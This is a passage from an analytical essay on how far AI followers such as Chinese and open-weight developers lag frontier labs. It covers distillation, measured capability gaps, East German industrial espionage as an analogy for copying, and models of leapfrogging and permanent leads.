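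*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, is more sceptical. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data, add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Its main check is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73. The essay splits the 600-fold saving roughly as follows:

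| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Optimisations for particular hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Excluding savings from better hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or slightly less than 2-fold a year. Even Cunningham and colleagues' higher estimate for GPT-2, 700-fold from better algorithms alone, averages about 2.5-fold a year. These rates are far below MIRI's. One possible reason is that MIRI looks at capabilities soon after they appear, when the first version is often wasteful and followers have a new model to learn from. A capability might get cheaper very quickly at first and then more slowly.

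The catch-up rate also predicts a follower's lag. Suppose the follower's largest training run uses a tenth of the leader's compute. If the compute needed to match the leader's model falls by a factor of r each year and the follower's compute grows by a factor of s, the follower matches that model after ln(10)/ln(r × s) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag if the follower's compute is constant | Lag if it grows fourfold a year |
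|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6.6 months |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 5.0 months |

With fourfold growth, which is close to the historical rate, a 16-fold shortage of compute and a 3-fold catch-up rate give a lag of about 13 months. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers expect the same lag for China from compute alone, while the measured lag is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress credits distillation with closing roughly half of the expected gap. Catch-up rates measured on real models already include that help, so rates of 10-fold and above give a lag much closer to the measured one.

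### Measured lags

Most estimates of the lag are based on when the leaders first had a model as good as a follower's best one. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared models on cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research compared the length of the cyberattack tasks that models can complete. Inc. Russia reports that NIST, the American standards institute, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analysis by scaling01 (2026), placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes.

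| Measured by | Followers | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, to October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average (4–14) |
| AISI | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 |
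| AISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| The Decoder (Lyptus) | Open-weight models, early 2026 | Length of cyberattack tasks | 5.7 |
| Inc. Russia (NIST) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Several capabilities | About 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |

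Gan's six months is within the range of these figures, but the gap depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 is less than two months behind on one index and about five on the other. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are easy to train for with reinforcement learning. Moonshot's own results show Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

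The range in AISI's latest result also comes from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that might take an expert 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI has fewer tests of the second kind, so it considers the network result weaker evidence. But AI research also involves long series of steps that depend on earlier ones, so the longer lag may be a better guide to how far behind a follower's automated researchers are.

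AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so comparing their results doesn't prove that the lag grew over the summer.

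A follower with a short backward-looking lag can still take a long time to match the leader's newest capability. scaling01 projects that Moonshot and Zhipu will match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, nearly nine months after its release. The two lags differ because progress comes in jumps. Just after the leader makes one, a follower may be close behind the leader's previous model but still far behind its newest.

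Public release dates also don't include the time when leaders use a model privately. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview, which may not have been the final one, by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. The earlier date is more relevant to the research loop, because a model can help with research as soon as staff have it. A follower that looks four months behind by release date could be five or six months behind the leader's internal systems.

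Some measures of the gap compare benchmark scores instead of time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trail US models by 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a small difference in score can correspond to several months of progress.

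Benchmarks are also a poor measure of usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, even though it came out only four months after o1. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If so, followers caught up in usefulness well after they caught up on benchmarks.

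### Why the lag has stayed fairly steady

Followers have been a few months behind for about three years. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind throughout the past year, despite constant talk of China catching up. scaling01's trend lines also show followers improving at roughly the leaders' pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

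| Developer | Points gained per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (without Mythos Preview) | 18.1 |
| Zhipu | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot AI | 13.8 |

This is what the catch-up equation predicts for a follower carried along by the leader, once the gap has settled.

However, the lag between two developers could also stay steady if they learned nothing from each other. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap has been stable because the compute gap has not changed much. Followers may simply be making the same progress as the leaders after a fixed delay, like the second car in Kokotajlo's analogy.

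The lag has also been steady partly because researchers compare the leader with whichever follower is best at the time, such as DeepSeek in January 2025, Zhipu in June 2026 and Moonshot a month later. Any one of these companies might have a much less regular record. The lag also depends on when leaders release their models. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty, and that this made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

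How trailing developers respond to sudden changes at the frontier is better evidence that they depend on the leaders. DeepSeek and Moonshot could have turned to reasoning models so soon after o1 by coincidence, but the timing is easier to explain if they were watching OpenAI.

A stronger test would be to see what happens when leaders block most distillation. If nothing else changed, an independent follower would keep its lag and a dependent one would fall further behind. Something like this may be starting. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. But it attributes this to export controls and immature Chinese chip technology as well as the crackdown on distillation, so a longer lag wouldn't show how much each contributed. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, had already said by April that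 the gap might really be widening.

### Catch-up before automated research

Human researchers, increasingly helped by AI, did most of this catching up, and many of them could distil the leaders' models. We therefore can't tell from the record how fast a follower with automated researchers and no distillation would move. The record also measures capability, so it doesn't show which of the leader's techniques the followers have. MIRI's compute estimates leave out experiments, so even a reliable 20-fold catch-up rate wouldn't mean that the follower's research took one-twentieth of the compute it used to.

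There is some evidence that followers use AI for their own research. Anthropic says Alibaba and SenseTime used Claude for research and engineering, but this claim comes from a leader and concerns the leader's model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better evidence of what a follower's own model can do. scaling01 places it level with Claude Fable 5 at the top of KernelBench, a test of writing fast GPU code, and notes that such code lets researchers test new architectures more quickly. Writing this code is a useful part of AI research, and progress at it is easy to measure, but the score doesn't show how much of Moonshot's research Kimi K3 does.

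The lag suggests that fully automated research has contributed little to catch-up so far. Kimi K3 falls between OpenAI models from February and March 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed only about 1% of its research with high-level supervision early in the year, compared with 26% in August. If research ability follows the index, a developer relying on Kimi K3 in July had a model about as good at research as those Anthropic was using when it had automated very little. The comparison is loose, because the figures come from different companies and the share also depends on how a company organises its work. But it implies that followers using their own models to automate research would reach Anthropic's August level around the turn of the year at the earliest.

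In April, Epoch AI described the research speed-up at leading companies as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expects that to change within a few years and warns that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap doesn't, because leaders can run more copies of better models. The lag held steady over the past three years, when neither leaders nor trailing developers had much of that advantage.

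## Whether a follower can pass the leader by copying

Copying has helped followers stay within a few months of the leaders. In principle it could also put a follower ahead, since a developer that copied every new technique and added a few of its own would have more techniques than the leader. But a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and the way of organising research that made it good at copying may make it bad at inventing.

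### Copying near the frontier

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997) models a leading country that invents new products and a following country that copies them. At first, copying is cheaper than inventing. The follower copies the easiest products first, so the cost of copying rises as fewer uncopied products remain, and the follower's growth slows towards the leader's.

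In the earlier example, a developer with no information used about 23 units of effort for each technique it found. Suppose copying a technique takes 23 units multiplied by the fraction of the leader's techniques that the follower already has. A follower with a quarter of them then needs about 6 units for the next one. With half it needs 11.5, and with nine tenths about 21, so copying saves it very little effort.

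Costs could easily rise this way in AI, because the leader has not yet published its newest techniques and fewer former employees know about them. Distillation is a partial exception, because a new model is about as easy to query as an old one, but distillation copies a model's capability and not the techniques used to build it.

In *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006) argue that a country's best growth strategy changes as it nears the frontier. Far from the frontier, a country does well with large investments and long relationships with established firms and managers, even mediocre ones, because scale and experience help with copying. Close to the frontier, growth depends more on invention, and so on replacing weak managers and firms with better ones. A country that keeps the first strategy too long can stop catching up. Governments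 may make this worse by protecting established firms, which then have the money and the motive to lobby for continued protection.

A version of the model with made-up numbers shows how the trap works. The follower's stock next year is a weighted sum of the leader's stock and its own. If the follower organises itself to copy, the weights are 0.5 on the leader's stock and 0.6 on its own. If it organises itself to invent, they are 0.2 and 1.0. The leader's stock grows 20% a year.

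| Follower's share of the leader's stock now | Share next year if organised to copy | Share next year if organised to invent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54% | 38% |
| 50% | 67% | 58% |
| 75% | 79% | 79% |
| 83% | 83% | 86% |

Copying works much better than the alternative for a follower that is far behind. The two strategies work equally well at 75%, and a follower that keeps copying past that point gets stuck at 83%. Its managers might notice too late, because copying has worked better in every year they can remember.

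### How slow the leader has to be

Gan gives an exact condition for overtaking. As before, a is the speed of the follower's own research, δ is the share of the gap that transfer closes each month and G is the gap. The leader now keeps moving, at a constant pace ν, so each month the gap changes by

ν − a − δG

The gap stops changing when this equals zero, which happens at

G = (ν − a)/δ

If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research does, this resting point is zero or more, and the follower never passes the leader. If the leader is slower, the resting point is negative, and the follower passes the leader after ln(1 + δG₀/(a − ν))/δ months, where G₀ is the starting gap.

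The follower in the earlier example was six months behind and needed 12 months to catch a halted leader. If the starting gap is set at 100 points, the follower's own research covers 3.4 points a month, δ is about 13%, and the leader covers 16.7 points a month at full speed. Suppose the leader slows to 5 or 2 points a month.

| Months since the leader slowed | Gap if the leader covers 5 points a month | Gap if the leader covers 2 points a month |
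|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 52 | 39 |
| 12 | 30 | 12 |
| 18 | 20 | 0 |
| 24 | 16 | Follower leads by 9 |

If the leader slows by 70%, to 5 points a month, its lead still settles at 12 points. At 2 points a month, it loses the lead after about 18 months.

The transfer rate δ doesn't affect whether the follower passes the leader. A higher δ brings the follower closer to the leader sooner, but transfer falls to zero as the gap closes, so only the follower's own research can take it past the leader. Copying can still help indirectly if it speeds up that research.

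In Gan's full model, the leader can stay ahead with very little capability research. At full speed, it puts half of its compute into this research. It could cut that share to about 0.86% and never lose the lead, although a path that takes 18 months at full speed would then take almost four years. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would pass it after about 20 months.

These thresholds are so low because Gan's follower does very little research of its own. At equal capability, both developers in the model get the same progress from the same research compute, so the leader stays ahead as long as it uses at least as much compute for research as the follower. If the follower has between a sixteenth and a seventh of the leader's compute, roughly the range of published estimates for China, the leader's minimum rises to between 3% and 7%. If their compute is equal, the minimum is the full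 50%, and the leader eventually loses its position if it makes any lasting cut.

Overtaking can also be temporary. Gan considers a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues. The follower overtakes the paused leader after about a year, but then has nobody to copy and advances at its own slow pace. The leader restarts with 64 times the compute it had at the start of the pause and surpasses human scientists in every field less than four months later, before the follower does. In the model, the former leader can't copy the follower. If it could, it would recover even faster.

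### What copying did to East German research

Gan treats the follower's own research as independent of how much the follower copies. East Germany's experience suggests that the two can compete. Western export controls kept much advanced technology out of the country, and the Stasi, its secret police, recruited informants in West German companies to get it. A surviving database lists 189,725 items that the informants sent from 1970 to 1989.

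In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson used this database to measure what the spying achieved. According to their 2017 working paper of the same title, they used the Stasi's keywords to match the items to 16 industries, then checked whether industries that received more information for their size closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three years.

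Without the Stasi's spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War, according to the published estimate. The working paper's estimate was less than half as large, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. As a check, the working paper repeated the analysis for 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information, and found no such effect.

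Most of the benefit came from a small part of what the spies obtained. The Stasi rated fewer than 3% of the items it assessed "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. The spying was also most effective in industries where East Germany was already fairly close to West Germany's level. The estimated effect was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the largest, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

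This seems to contradict Barro and Sala-i-Martin, who expect copying to get harder near the frontier. Both could be right, because spies deliver secrets that a follower can't easily copy in other ways, and engineers near the frontier are better able to use them. This suggests that stolen AI research notes might help a close follower more than a distant one, unless automated researchers make up for the distant follower's lack of skill.

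The spying also reduced East Germany's own research, at least as measured by patents. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while patenting in the corresponding West German industries didn't change. The working paper simulates what would have happened without espionage, once with patenting held at its actual level and once with patenting allowed to recover. The difference between the two simulations implies that the loss of domestic research cancelled about a quarter of the benefit from espionage. Patents are a rough measure of research, especially in a planned economy, but the result fits the Stasi's claim that espionage had saved the country money on research and development.

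Electronics, including computers, is the closest parallel to AI because it was changing fast and was the Stasi's main industrial target. West German productivity in the industry was 4.8 times East German productivity in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without the spying. Extensive copying therefore slowed the gap's growth but didn't stop it. In Gan's terms, the leader's pace was well above the follower's own.

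In an article reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson says of espionage, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." The historian Kristie Macrakis says in the same article that East Germany had early successes, such as reverse engineering IBM's 360 mainframe, but got stuck when it tried to make an advanced memory chip. That project needed far more informants and embargoed goods, and by then easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research.

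Some historians doubt that the spying helped much. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin uses the career of one of East Germany's most capable spies to challenge the Stasi's reputation for economic relevance. A single career is weaker evidence than the whole database, though it can show waste that an average hides. The Soviet Union also had trouble using what it stole, which often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

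An AI follower differs from East Germany in at least two important ways. It can hire from abroad, read the field's papers and rent foreign chips, so it has many more ways to build on what it copies. It also doesn't have to let its own research decline. East Germany had a limited number of engineers and couldn't easily replace skills it had let lapse. A developer with automated researchers can run more copies of them if it has the compute. Compute would then be the main resource that copying diverts from invention.

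### ByteDance gives up distillation

At least one large follower, ByteDance, has decided that copying is holding it back. In July 2026, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI division to stop distilling any models from outside the company. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation essentially replicates what Claude can already do, and that it would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader.

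The Information, an American technology publication, reported another reason, to avoid angering the White House. Both explanations could be true. A company facing American pressure over distillation would have good reason to present a concession as a strategy. LatePost also paraphrased Zhang rather than publishing a transcript.

ByteDance's earlier policy partly supports the strategic explanation. The company had already banned distillation of closed models in 2023, after distilling from OpenAI's. On paper, the new rule mainly extends the ban to open-weight models, whose distillation American officials have not been complaining about. However, if staff had been ignoring the 2023 rule, the new one may have been a way to enforce it.

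Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind because of the ban, the Hindustan Times reports, but the company has other revenue and can afford to offer weaker models for a while. Under Gan's equation, if the follower in the earlier example halves its transfer while the leader continues at full speed, the follower's own research must become about three times as fast just to keep the gap at 100 points. ByteDance may lose less than that follower, because it still has papers, new employees and the knowledge of what others have achieved.

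Poorer rivals may be unable to make the same choice. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data led some Chinese developers to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". Competition between them makes delay risky, and letting another company test an idea first is a safer use of scarce compute. Because these decisions are sensible for each company in the short run, a follower can end up in the trap that Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti describe.

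The Hindustan Times compares such a follower to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fits a developer that only distils. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance also do their own research, so whether they can pass the leader depends on whether that research could ever be faster than the leader's.

### Ways past the leader

Leaders sometimes lose their position, and Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) offer an explanation in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*. A leading country has long experience with the current technology. When a new one appears, it is at first no better than the old one is for experienced users, so the leader's firms have no reason to switch. The lagging country has lower wages and less experience to give up, so its firms adopt the new technology. If that technology has more room for improvement, the lagging country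 moves ahead.

Suppose that a leader scores 10 with the old method and a follower scores 3, and that anyone who starts on the new method scores 4 but could eventually reach 20. Switching immediately lowers the leader's score by 6 points and raises the follower's by 1. The follower therefore switches first and gets a head start on the method that can eventually score higher.

An AI leader is less likely to make this mistake than a leading country. In the model, what a firm learns spreads to the whole national industry, so no single firm has enough reason to accept losses now in order to learn. A large AI developer keeps most of the benefit of its own experiments, and it can test a new method with a small part of its compute while its main models continue to use the old one. It could still misjudge which new method is promising. Its chips, software and customers may also suit the old method,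 which would slow a full switch.

Chinese developers have shown that followers can produce original techniques. AI Under Heaven credits them with leading the world in efficiency research, citing DeepSeek's memory-saving MLA. But Tang Jie of Zhipu says that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing their underlying principles. DeepSeek also followed an American lead in choosing its field. A source told the newsletter that the launch of ChatGPT persuaded DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models. Liang warned in July 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original.

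A follower also has to keep its original techniques secret for long enough to matter. Suppose the leader has 100 techniques, and a follower copies 95 of them and invents 10 of its own. If the techniques are equally useful and the leader copies none of the 10, the follower is ahead by 105 to 100, even though the leader invented ten times as much. If the leader copies six of the 10, it leads by 106 to 105. DeepSeek published both MLA and GRPO, so American developers could use them immediately.

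A follower probably has the best chance of passing the leader by copying if the leader is bad at keeping secrets and the follower is good at it. Gan's model excludes this possibility because it measures each developer by a single number and lets the follower copy only while its number is lower. But two developers with equally capable models may know quite different techniques, in which case each would have something to copy from the other.

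Automated researchers could make it easier for a follower to stop copying at the right time. A company whose human engineers have spent years reproducing other people's work may need to retrain or replace many of them. A developer can move an automated researcher from reproducing the leader's optimiser to working on a new architecture just by changing its instructions. The imitation trap should therefore be much weaker when automated researchers do most of the work.

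Some of what a copier lacks would take longer to acquire. It may have few reinforcement learning environments of its own, little practice at large speculative experiments and no record of which original ideas have already failed. Current agents are also worst at choosing research directions, and a follower that stops copying has to choose its own without the leader's example.

The leader can reassign its automated researchers as quickly as the follower can. If a new method starts to look better, the leader can move a million copies to it within a day, along with more compute than the follower has. The flexibility that lets a follower stop imitating therefore also lets the leader abandon its old technology, which removes much of the follower's chance to overtake that Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon describe. On balance, this flexibility may help the leader more.

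### When a lead becomes permanent

Instead of being passed, a leader could extend its lead until no follower can realistically close it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, models this with two economies, a leader and a follower, that both use AI able to do all human work. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware, which together determine the gap in income.

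Catch-up enters through a single coefficient, λₓ, which is unrelated to the λ for duplicated work. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gap in AI quality changes each year by

λₓ × quality gap + β × deployment gap

where β measures how much an economy learns from using AI. If λₓ is negative, diffusion and copying shrink the gap. At −0.14, they would halve it in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λₓ is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve faster, and the gap feeds on itself.

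Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About 20% returned to parity. Between 39% and 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was set to keep growing, but slowly. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

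The high share of extreme outcomes depends heavily on the range for λₓ, −0.30 to 0.50. Every value in that range is equally likely, so about five eighths of the simulations have a positive λₓ, meaning that the lead reinforces itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. That is about 78% of the runs with a positive λₓ, compared with 5 or 6% of those with a negative one. The model is therefore much better evidence of what follows from a self-reinforcing lead than of how likely such a lead is.

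The range may also understate how fast AI developers copy one another. Its lower end draws on estimates of how quickly ordinary research loses its value, and implies that diffusion takes at least 2.3 years to halve a gap. In Gan's calibration, transfer alone would halve a fixed gap in about six and a half months. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because λₓ combines copying with the leader's own acceleration and applies to a whole economy. But if copying is anywhere near as fast as Gan assumes, the leader's research loop would have to be much stronger than in most of Sytsma's simulations for the lead to grow.

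Sytsma notes that the model could be extended so that catch-up gets stronger as the gap widens, as in Nelson and Phelps's equation. Fewer leads would then grow, and some that now grow without limit would settle at a very large but finite size.

A follower in the model has little time to respond. Sytsma tested policies that slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once its income is five times the follower's. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the strongest version prevented it in only 12% when λₓ was positive, compared with 93% when λₓ was negative. In a shorter summary with the same title, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with a self-reinforcing lead and 14.5 years without one.

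The summary also argues that matching the leader's models may not be enough. A follower can close the capability gap with more efficient training, as DeepSeek seemed to do in January 2025, and still be far behind in data centres and the use of AI across its economy. In a few of the simulations, the leader reached a 100-fold advantage even though its techniques kept leaking, because it reinvested its higher income in hardware faster than the follower could.
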